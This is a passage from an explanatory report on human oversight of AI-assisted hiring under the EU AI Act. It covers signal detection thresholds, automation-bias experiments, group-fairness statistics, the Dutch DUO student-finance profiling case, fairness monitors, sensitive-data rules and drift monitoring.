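If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and hits and correct rejections have a value of zero, the best threshold for the first system is a likelihood ratio of 1.9, very close to the one the manager already uses. For the second system it is 9.9. If she moves her threshold that far and her d′ stays at 1.8, she will raise about 15 false alarms instead of 99, but she will catch only three or four of the ten errors. Anyone who counted her misses would think she had become careless, even though she had adjusted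 correctly to a system that is seldom wrong.

The result depends on the weight assigned to each kind of error in the formula. If wrongly rejecting an applicant is 50 times as bad as watching a recording unnecessarily, the manager should keep her old threshold even with the better system. False alarms take up the employer's working time, while most of the harm from a miss falls on the applicant. A manager whose group leader wants vacancies filled quickly may therefore set a higher threshold than she would if she gave proper weight to applicants' rights.

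So far we have assumed that the manager's sensitivity (d′) stays constant, which may be too optimistic. People find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate outputs as AI systems become more advanced, according to In-Mind. For example, when a good transcriber writes fluent sentences, an occasional "left" in place of "led" is harder to notice than a poor transcriber's gibberish. If the remaining errors look more like correct outputs, d′ falls as errors become rarer.

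Rare errors also make it hard to measure how well the manager detects them. If she reviews 200 scores, two of which are wrong, and flags both, her hit rate is 100 percent, and z(100%) is infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors. Her hit rate then becomes 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83 percent, which is usable but still based on only two errors.

### What the manager can know that the system doesn't

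*Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness in the AI Act, lists contextual sensitivity among the things people may bring to a decision. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect domain experts to judge outputs by their knowledge of the field and the particular context. Sensitivity to context depends on evidence, and the manager contributes most when she has evidence that the score doesn't already reflect.

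An applicant who spent six years organising supplies for a relief agency may describe leadership in terms that few of the 1,000 applicants in the training data used. Her low score may reflect how unusual she is rather than how well she would do the job. The manager may know what such work involves, and may also know that the job has changed, for instance that the team has just taken on customers in Lisbon and an applicant's Portuguese is now an advantage.

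Checking a garbled recording takes less expertise, because the manager can listen to it. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, which examines speech recognition for transcribing police interviews, recommends that the examiner check and correct the transcript and that the speaker or a representative have the chance to object to inaccuracies. The applicant who said "I led the audit" would spot the mistake at once if the employer showed her the transcript.

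The same article quotes the view that people will often catch only obvious failures or outliers, and it warns that human transcribers can add bias, perhaps because they like or dislike the suspect. Such bias varies between people and cases, so it is harder to measure than a fault that a speech recogniser repeats. Similarly, a hiring manager may believe she understands an applicant's unusual background when she is only reacting to an accent. Her extra information raises her sensitivity only if it is relevant to whether the score is wrong.

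Useful evidence also has to reach her and influence her judgement. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions for this: a cue must be relevant and available, and the person must detect it and use it correctly. The paper is about how people judge whether a whole AI system deserves trust, but the conditions also make sense for single outputs.

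The word error rate is relevant because transcription errors can lower a score. Human-like features are an irrelevant cue, since a designer can add them to any system, good or bad, but they may still affect people's trust. For example, a friendly synthetic voice that read out the scores would give the manager no information about their quality.

The provider and the employer decide whether the user has access to cues such as the recording. Even when information is available, she may miss it if it is behind an inconspicuous link or if she is short of time. On a busy afternoon, for example, she is likely to overlook a small grey warning about the audio that appears beside each of 200 scores.

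Finally, she has to interpret the cue correctly. If she sees a word error rate of 30 percent, she might conclude that the applicant speaks unclearly and mark the applicant down further, when she should distrust the score. Schlicker and colleagues also cite evidence that a few personal experiences with a system influence laypeople more than results from large-scale tests do. Ten plausible scores on the first morning could therefore reassure the manager more than they should, particularly if wrong scores are rare enough that ten correct ones in a row are likely anyway.

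### When nobody knows the right score

Calculating the hit rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is simple for a transcript, which anyone can compare with the recording. It is usually harder for a fit score, because the employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and two experienced managers can disagree about the same interview.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring to illustrate the problem. Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so an overseer may have to judge whether an output is fair. It isn't clear whether she must follow the provider's interpretation of fairness, and ideas of a fair outcome may also change over time. If a manager agrees with a job candidate's score of 38 and nobody can establish what the score should have been, it is very hard to show that she deferred too much to the system.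 The article concludes that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred.

Langer and colleagues think that signal detection theory can still handle unfairness if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. The choice affects what the manager needs to see. If the standard is that a score must not depend on anything irrelevant to the job, such as the quality of a microphone, one file may be enough to reveal a violation. If the standard compares groups of applicants, the manager needs more than one file to detect a violation.

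### Automation bias

Automation bias can lower sensitivity or raise the threshold. In an influential 1996 description, the psychologists Mosier and Skitka referred to using automation "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A manager who stops opening the recordings because the scores usually look right has less evidence, so her sensitivity falls. If she still opens them but hesitates to contradict the system, her sensitivity may stay the same while her threshold rises.

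A change of the second kind may not show up in ordinary performance figures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that measure only people's accuracy and how often they agree with the AI. It argues that a system which gives recommendations can shift the amount of evidence people require, even when their accuracy doesn't change. A hypothesis-driven system, which helps people weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, leaves their thresholds close to those of people working without AI. In the interview system, the hypothesis-driven approach would mean showing the manager which answers count for and against an applicant before, or instead of, giving her a number.

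Experiments on automation bias use tasks where the researchers know the right answer. This makes errors easy to count, but it also makes the tasks less like hiring, where the right answer isn't known.

#### Physicians and a failing AI system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. The study recruited 48 people in Germany. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors in training, and only 11 had more experience.

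Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

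Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half had to answer first, then look at the recommendation and decide whether to change their answer. Psychologists call this procedure *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think about the case before the system can influence them.

Assisted accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants followed it in about 42 percent of cases. Unassisted accuracy, measured in the group that answered before seeing the recommendation, didn't fall significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, assisted accuracy was lower than unassisted accuracy. On balance, seeing the recommendation led people in that group to abandon correct answers they had already given.

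Answering first didn't help overall. In the last block, the group that answered first scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The reversal may not mean much, because individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 members. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that an employer can solve the problem by having the manager write down her own rating before seeing the score.

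After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5 percent. Trust fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Confidence fell by a similar amount but started falling earlier, even in the first answers of people whose unassisted accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

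In the first block, participants were too willing to overrule a good system. The system alone would have scored 90 percent, with one mistake in ten recordings, but participants using it scored 81 percent. Even if none of them corrected that mistake, they must have overridden almost 10 percent of its correct answers. If all of them corrected it, they must have overridden about 21 percent. The same participants were also too willing to follow a useless system.

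Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests of successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. In their study, participants working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone while it was reliable, and they did worse than people working alone once it became unreliable. Gaube and colleagues use a stricter standard, "synergy", which requires the combination to outperform both the person and the AI.

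The design limits how far these results apply elsewhere. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The decline from 90 percent to zero took only 40 recordings, but a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The last block combined a total failure with mismatched displays, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants also had no patient to examine and almost no clinical background, so they lacked much of the context a local user might use to catch an error. On the other hand, they worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, whereas they would have less time in a busy clinic.

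In signal detection theory, measuring sensitivity requires both right and wrong outputs, but the last block contained only wrong ones. A participant who reversed every recommendation would have scored 100 percent there without listening to anything. The 58 percent score therefore measures how often participants resisted wrong advice, but not how well they could distinguish it from good advice.

#### Teachers and harsh marks

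The direction of an error may also affect whether people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark on a pupil's exercise. The mark was always 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw one that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. They assigned teachers to these versions at random.

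A teacher could detect the error from a list beside the exercise that showed which of the five answers were correct. Working out the fair mark from this list took only seconds. The researchers then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who believed it came from an algorithm about 1.6 points. In the researchers' regression, the algorithm label widened the gap by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22 percent of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

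Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how teachers perceived the algorithm's ability and responsibility. Teachers who thought it competent were more likely to leave its harsh mark unchanged. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because teachers on average rated the source of a mark less favourably when it was an algorithm, including when the mark was harsh. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most, and these are people an employer might choose to work with a new AI system.

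Each teacher saw only one exercise in an online survey, and their answers didn't affect a real pupil's future. All the marks were wrong, so this study, like the last block of the heart-sound experiment, can't separate sensitivity from response bias. But the pupil's work was the same under either label, so the teachers who saw the algorithm label either looked at the work less carefully or were less willing to act on what they saw.

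The teachers were worst at questioning an AI's verdict when it was too severe. If this result carries over to hiring, managers will be worst at questioning scores that are undeservedly low. Applicants with those scores are rejected unless the manager questions them, whereas an applicant with an undeservedly high score gets an in-person interview, where the manager can discover the mistake.

#### Warnings about AI error

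An employer could warn the manager that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour gave the answer. People could do this well on their own, but the simulated AI system made mistakes in a consistent direction, either finding disease where there was none or overlooking it.

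The first experiment, with 175 university students, compared two ways of giving the same information. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, another learned that it was right 80 percent of the time, and a third received no figure. The group that learned the error rate followed fewer bad recommendations than the group that learned the accuracy rate. A provider that writes "95 percent accurate" in its instructions for the interview system might therefore make managers more vigilant by writing "wrong for 1 applicant in 20" instead.

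Vicente and Matute also tested whether people keep an AI system's bias after they stop using it. Participants classified 60 samples with the AI's help and then 25 without it. Emphasising errors reduced the bias they carried into the second phase, as did a general warning about AI errors and biases in the second experiment. Without either measure, a manager who has worked with the interview system for a year might mark down the same kinds of answers as the system, even when she puts its score aside and watches the recording herself.

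The third experiment added a group that received the warning but no AI assistance. The warning partly protected people who used the AI, but they still made more errors than those who worked alone. This comparison is weak evidence about tasks at which an AI system is better than its users, because the task was easy and the system had a built-in fault. But it shows that people who know about the risk of error may still do worse with a faulty system than without it.

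Unlike the teachers, these participants responded similarly to errors in both directions. One possible reason is that a needlessly harsh mark seems strict, which people may take as a sign of competence, whereas a mistake about an invented disease doesn't suggest strictness. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right.

#### Losing the skill to check

All these experiments were short. Over months or years, a local user may also lose some of the skill that checking requires. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at several centres performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced AI assistance. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. The study was observational and did not assign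 doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could also have contributed.

Schlicker and colleagues cite that study when they warn that long reliance on an accurate system may erode doctors' diagnostic skills and confidence. They suggest that making people judge each case first might preserve those skills, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. It would also take more time. In the interview system, lost skill would matter most on the day the technician stopped the scoring module, because every remaining applicant would then depend on a manager who had not assessed anyone from scratch for a year.

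## Unequal treatment of groups: what one case hides and many cases show

Even a manager who has lost none of her skill can't tell from one file whether the interview system passes fewer non-native speakers than native speakers. To find out, someone has to count results across many people.

### Fairness to a person and fairness between groups

*Individual fairness* means that a system treats similar people similarly. The applicant whose bad microphone turned "led the audit" into "left the audit" can complain of unfair treatment in this sense if someone who gave the same answers over a good microphone scored 20 points more. One comparison can establish the complaint, even if the other person is hypothetical.

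*Better together* defines *group fairness* as different demographic groups receiving proportionally similar outcomes. Researchers measure it in several ways. *Demographic parity* requires the system to pass the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to pass the same share of each group's suitable applicants, and *equalized odds* requires the same for unsuitable applicants as well. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for not specifying a fairness metric, so the provider or the employer has to choose one.

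All these measures compare rates, and a rate is a property of a set of decisions. A pass rate of 24 percent, for example, can't describe a single applicant, who either passes or doesn't.

A system can be fair in one sense and unfair in the other. If it ignored the recordings and passed three in ten applicants at random, every group would have about the same pass rate in the long run, but two people with identical answers could get opposite results. A system that always gives identical answers the same score may still pass a smaller share of a group whose members tend to describe their work in less familiar terms.

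### How many applicants it takes to see a gap

Suppose the system passes everyone who scores 50 or more, and over the long run 30 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B pass. The manager has seen 20 applicants from each group, and the technician has data on 2,000 from each. Both want to know whether the gap is more than chance.

The usual test divides the observed gap by the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

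z = (pA − pB) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × 2 ÷ n]

pA and pB are the two groups' pass rates, p is the pass rate for both groups combined (27 percent), and n is the number of applicants in each group. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the groups had the same underlying pass rate, chance would produce a z that extreme about one time in 20.

| | Manager | Technician |
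|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group | 20 | 2,000 |
| Expected passes, group A | 6 | 600 |
| Expected passes, group B | About 5 | 480 |
| Typical gap from chance alone | 14 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| z for a gap of 6 points | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The manager's evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In about 40 percent of batches of this size, group B would do as well as group A or better, and she might then sincerely report that the system seems, if anything, to favour group B. Her chance of getting a statistically significant result is about 7 percent, while the technician would almost certainly get one.

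To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent level, an overseer needs this many applicants from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] ÷ (pA − pB)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The answer is about 855 applicants per group. If the manager sees 20 applicants from each group every month, she will need more than three and a half years, and the system may well have changed by then. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more applicants, about 3,550 per group for a gap of 3 points with group B at 27 percent.

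The technician also learns that about 120 more members of group B would have passed if the group had passed at group A's rate. But he can't say which 120, because the figures don't show which people the system scored wrongly.

### What the totals miss

Equal pass rates can hide unequal errors. Suppose each group has 2,000 applicants, of whom 600 would do the job well:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
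| Suitable applicants who pass | 540 | 400 |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 60 | 200 |
| All who pass | 600 (30%) | 600 (30%) |
| Suitable applicants who fail | 60 | 200 |

The system passes 90 percent of suitable applicants in group A but only 67 percent in group B, where it wrongly rejects 200 people. A dashboard that shows only pass rates would show no difference between the groups, because wrong acceptances in group B offset the wrong rejections there.

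To find this fault, the technician needs to know which applicants were suitable, including any the employer rejected. Managers can help estimate this by assessing a random sample of recordings without seeing the scores. Their judgements are fallible, but the technician can compare the scores with them. The system-level check therefore depends on people who review single cases.

Comparing groups by one trait at a time can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose the system passes 36 percent of both native-speaking women and non-native men, but only 24 percent of both native-speaking men and non-native women. If the four groups are equally large, men and women both pass at 30 percent, and so do native and non-native speakers. The technician will find the gap only if he looks at combinations of sex and native language, and each combination contains fewer people than the groups it comes from.

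Checking many combinations raises the risk of false alarms. If he makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level and the system treats every group alike, he has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, he then needs about 1,630 applicants per group to detect the original gap, nearly twice as many as before. For a group with 50 members, no statistical method will reveal a 6-point gap, and reading the files may be the only check available.

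The totals also don't show the cause of a gap. Group B's lower pass rate, 24 percent compared with 30, could come from a transcriber that mishears an accent or from an advertisement that attracted less experienced applicants from that group.

The cause of a gap between groups matters legally. EU law treats a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage as *indirect discrimination*, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80 percent of whom were women. The EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination. An employer might be able to justify a gap that reflects experience the job really requires, but could hardly justify one caused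 by faulty transcription. To tell the two apart, someone has to check individual files, for example by comparing the transcripts of 50 rejected applicants from each group with their recordings.

### Hiring and lending professionals with a biased AI

A gap can also arise when people decide what to do with the AI system's score. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system, and Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

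The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. Their results served as measures of job performance and reliability as borrowers, and the researchers used them to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" AI used the same information except gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

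Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 professionals worked without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a plainer warning than most real managers would get.

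Without AI, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, their preference for women disappeared, but their nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were equally likely to follow either system, so the warning about discrimination did not make them trust the generic AI less.

The professionals didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their stated preferences for a gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The generic AI thus shifted decisions in a discriminatory direction without replacing the professionals' existing biases.

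No single choice could have revealed any of this, because someone who picks a German man with a good income over an Italian woman with a better interview can give a respectable reason for it. The pattern appeared only when the researchers analysed almost 17,000 choices together. The result for the fair AI also shows that the technician has to measure both the AI's recommendations and the invitations that managers actually send. If he tested only the recommendations, he might find no problem with them even though the invitations still favoured one nationality.

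In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. They also believed they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. The experiment can't test that belief, because they saw only a short table about each applicant and never met or heard anyone. Real managers have more information, which may help them correct the AI or may let their own biases influence decisions more.

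### Biased selection at the Dutch student finance agency

The Dutch agency DUO, which pays student grants, provides a real case. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO looked for students who claimed it while living at home. A simple algorithm gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Under the scoring table, which Holstege and colleagues reproduce, an 18-year-old at the lowest levels of vocational education who lived within a kilometre of the parents typically scored 120, or "very high risk". A 22-year-old university student more than 50 kilometres away scored 12.

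DUO's process had what is usually called a human in the loop, because an employee rather than the score decided which students to investigate. The employee went down the list for each region, starting with the highest scores, and chose students by hand, following work instructions. Inspectors then visited some of them at home.

DUO didn't register students' migration background, as Privacy-Web notes, so nobody at the agency could compare groups directly. The first count came from journalists, who asked 70 lawyers in June 2023 about their cases against DUO. Thirty-two replied, and 367 of their 376 clients had a migrant background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). This was alarming but not conclusive, since people who go to court may differ from the rest of those DUO investigated.

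The national statistics office then supplied group figures on more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a supplement to a report on preventing bias, compares students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin at each step. The main figures are for 2014:

| Step | How much more often it happened to students with a non-European background |
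|---|---|
| The algorithm rated them high risk | 2.0 times |
| Employees selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They received a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The manual step made the disparity worse. Employees were 5.5 times as likely to select students with a non-European background among those the algorithm had rated high risk, and 1.8 times as likely among those rated low risk. Part of the 5.5 may reflect differences within the high-risk category, which covered every score from 60 up, but the employees were clearly not correcting the algorithm's bias.

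Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual employees were prejudiced, though it did not investigate how the bias in their selection arose. The work instructions may have contributed. For example, they excluded student housing from home visits, and employees considered whether a student was registered with relatives. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the consultancy PwC, which investigated for the education minister, also blamed officials' choices, including more checks in areas with many immigrants. An employee who checked a student registered at an aunt's flat near the parents' home had a plausible reason, but applying the same reasons thousands of times singled out one group.

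The agency's own results did not expose the bias either. Suppose 5 percent of students in each of two groups of 10,000 misuse the grant, and inspectors visit 600 students at random in the first group and 100 in the second. They will find about 30 cases in the first group and five in the second, which seems to confirm that the first group cheats more. Algorithm Audit describes this kind of magnifying-glass effect at DUO. The data can't show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the random sample that might have answered the question was too small.

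Reviewing individual complaints didn't solve the problem either. Students with a non-European background made up 79 to 85 percent of those who objected to DUO's findings in the years studied. DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin, so the reviews themselves showed no bias. But deciding whether one student lived at her address didn't change how DUO selected other students.

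According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), DUO staff and students' lawyers raised concerns about bias between 2010 and 2023, but the agency did not investigate them sufficiently. Courts apparently didn't examine the selection method until October 2024, when one annulled a decision because DUO had used a discriminatory risk profile to select the student. By then the government had apologised, and it later set aside 61 million euros in compensation. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had no objective justification for its risk factors. DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

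### Tools that make the comparison for the local user

The manager can't gather thousands of cases, but software can give her a comparison for the case she is reviewing. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor that checks each output for individual unfairness. It alters the applicant's data to create hypothetical applicants, runs the system on them, and looks for the one whose result is hardest to reconcile with the real applicant's.

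Someone must first decide how to measure the difference between two applicants and the difference between two results. They must also choose a function, f, that sets the largest difference in results that a given difference between applicants can justify. The monitor then calculates:

fairness score = f(difference between applicants) − difference between results

A negative score means the results differ by more than the limit. The monitor divides the score by the limit so that the manager can compare cases. Suppose the limit is 5 points for a real applicant and a hypothetical one who differs only slightly. If the real applicant scores 38 and the hypothetical one 58, the fairness score is 5 − 20 = −15. Dividing by 5 gives −3, which means the gap is four times the limit.

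Biewer and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an invented university employee who oversees a system that scores 4,096 applicants for a doctoral programme. The monitor flags three of them. Alexa's score is low enough for rejection, but a hypothetical applicant who differs only in having attended the university ranked just below hers scores much higher. The employee finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the lower-ranked university, so the flag on one applicant has led her to possible racial discrimination. Another applicant, John, scores far better than his hypothetical counterpart. She examines his file, finds poor results, and rejects him.

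In signal detection terms, such a flag could raise the manager's sensitivity. How much it helps depends on the limit and the measures of difference, and choosing these well is an open research problem. A negative score proves that the system broke the chosen rule, but because the search stops after a set time, a positive score may only mean that the monitor did not find a violation in time. Some hypothetical applicants will also be implausible, and the manager has to recognise and dismiss them.

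The monitor's position in the interview system also affects what it can detect. If it checks only the scoring module, it starts from the finished transcript and treats "left the audit" as what the applicant said. To detect the effect of a bad microphone, it would also have to alter the audio and rerun the transcriber.

More fundamentally, a system can pass this kind of check and still disadvantage a group. DUO's algorithm gave the same score to students with the same details, whatever their origin. Since origin wasn't an input, a monitor couldn't have varied it. The monitor might have flagged that the score of an 18-year-old at the lowest levels of vocational education dropped from 90 to 60 if the student lived one metre more than 10 kilometres from their parents, but that flaw isn't what made the algorithm discriminatory.

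Flags become more informative when someone collects them. Biewer and colleagues advise that an overseer who sees many flags or a worrying pattern should make sure nobody uses the system until the cause is clear.

An employer could also show managers figures on their own decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. With 20 applicants from each group, such figures would mostly reflect chance, and a manager might try to correct a bias she doesn't have. The figures would be more useful if the employer pooled several managers' decisions or waited until each manager had reviewed enough applicants.

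### Data on sensitive traits

To compare groups, the technician needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Leaving a trait out of the system's inputs doesn't prevent discrimination, as DUO discovered, and not recording the trait at all makes discrimination harder to detect.

A tool can avoid this problem by searching for disadvantaged groups without anyone naming them in advance. Holstege and colleagues used such a tool on DUO's 2014 data on 214,599 students. It starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which outcomes vary most. The researchers formed the clusters using 80 percent of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20 percent, because a search for large gaps in any dataset will find some by chance.

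The tool found three clusters, in which the algorithm had rated 3, 19 and 50 percent of students high risk. Using the statistics office's figures, the researchers estimated that 10, 17 and 41 percent of the students in these clusters had a non-European migration background. The tool formed its clusters from the same three characteristics that the algorithm used, so it largely identified the students whom the algorithm scored highly. Only the statistics office's figures showed that these students disproportionately belonged to a protected group.

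Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender and age are not among them, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but comparing ethnic groups requires a specific legal basis.

The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, deployers' actions can also cause bias, which fits the Joint Research Centre's findings about professionals. The permission already applies, ahead of the high-risk rules, so that providers can prepare for them.

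The employer may now process applicants' ethnic origin if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
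- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls, and the employer documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

These conditions make some system-level checks difficult. The ban on sharing appears to stop employers from sending applicants' ethnic origin to the provider, which may be the only party able to reach 855 people per group because it can combine data from many customers. Employers could perhaps send anonymous totals instead. Because of the deletion rule, an employer that has fixed a bias may need to collect new data to check whether the bias has returned.

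Article 4a doesn't require deployers to look for bias, so an employer that never compares ethnic groups doesn't breach it. Providers of high-risk systems, by contrast, will have to examine their data for bias under Article 10 once the high-risk rules apply. Article 4a also covers only AI systems and models, and Amnesty International considers it unclear whether an algorithm as simple as DUO's meets the Act's definition of an AI system. If it doesn't, an agency using one would need a legal basis outside Article 4a.

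The access rules fit a division between local users and supervisors. The technician can keep data on ethnic origin separate from the application files and use it only to compare groups, while the manager decides whom to invite without seeing that data.

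## Declining performance and repeated faults: how supervisors monitor a system over time

A system that treats every group alike in March can still perform worse for everyone by September, even if nobody has changed the software. Suppose the employer starts accepting interviews through a phone app in May. More applicants then record their answers on a bus or in a noisy kitchen, and the transcriber makes more mistakes than it did when the provider tested it.

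This is *drift*, a change in the cases a system receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes, which can make the system's outputs worse. The noisy recordings are an example of *data drift*, which *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* defines as a systematic shift in the distribution of a model's inputs. In *concept drift*, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, if the job moves from a shop counter to an online chat, applicants still give the same answers, but an answer about calming an angry queue predicts success less well.

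Local users often don't notice a decline, as the heart-sound experiment showed. The technician is more likely to notice it because he can compare this month's figures with last year's.

### From the log to an investigation

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. A technician first decides what to measure and which values count as normal. Software then collects the data, compares them with the normal range and sends an alarm if they fall outside it. Someone then has to find the cause before the problem can be fixed. In the 94 sources the paper reviews, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setup and investigation.

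This monitoring depends on the log. For each applicant, the interview system should record the date, the software version, the audio quality, the transcript, the score and what the manager did with it. Supervisors can use the version number to check whether a jump in errors coincides with an update, and the transcript can help them tell whether a low score came from the transcriber or the scoring module. Gaube and colleagues recommend similar detail in air traffic control, where the log would keep the wind estimates and waypoint calculations behind each predicted flight path so that experts can trace why a prediction was wrong.

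The technician can compute four kinds of measure from these records and from what people tell him:

| Measure | Example from the interview system | When he has it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of recordings with poor audio | At once | Errors on recordings that look normal |
| Outputs | Average score, or share of applicants above 50 | At once | Errors that cancel out |
| Errors against known outcomes | Transcripts that differ from the recording; job performance of people hired | Within days for transcripts, after a year or more for job performance | Cases whose outcome nobody learns |
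| Complaints and reports | Managers' fault reports, applicants' appeals | When someone notices and speaks up | Faults that nobody recognises |

For inputs and outputs, he compares two distributions. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, list dozens of ways to do this. One common choice is the population stability index, which sorts cases into categories and adds up one term for each:

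PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Suppose 70 percent of recordings used to have good audio, 20 percent fair and 10 percent poor, and the shares are now 55, 25 and 20 percent. The index is about 0.12, which is a moderate shift by a common rule of thumb that treats a value below 0.1 as little change and a value above 0.25 as a large one. From this the technician can tell that the recordings have changed, but not whether the scores have become less accurate. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes the same dilemma in hospitals, where indirect measures can miss drift that matters to patients, while direct ones need outcome data that may not be available.

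To set a normal range, the technician picks a baseline period in which someone confirmed that the system was working, and looks at how much each measure varied. If recent graduates apply mainly in June, a baseline from February will make every June look like a fault. If the transcriber was already failing on one accent during the baseline, that failure will count as normal. A range that is too narrow produces so many false alarms that people stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue.

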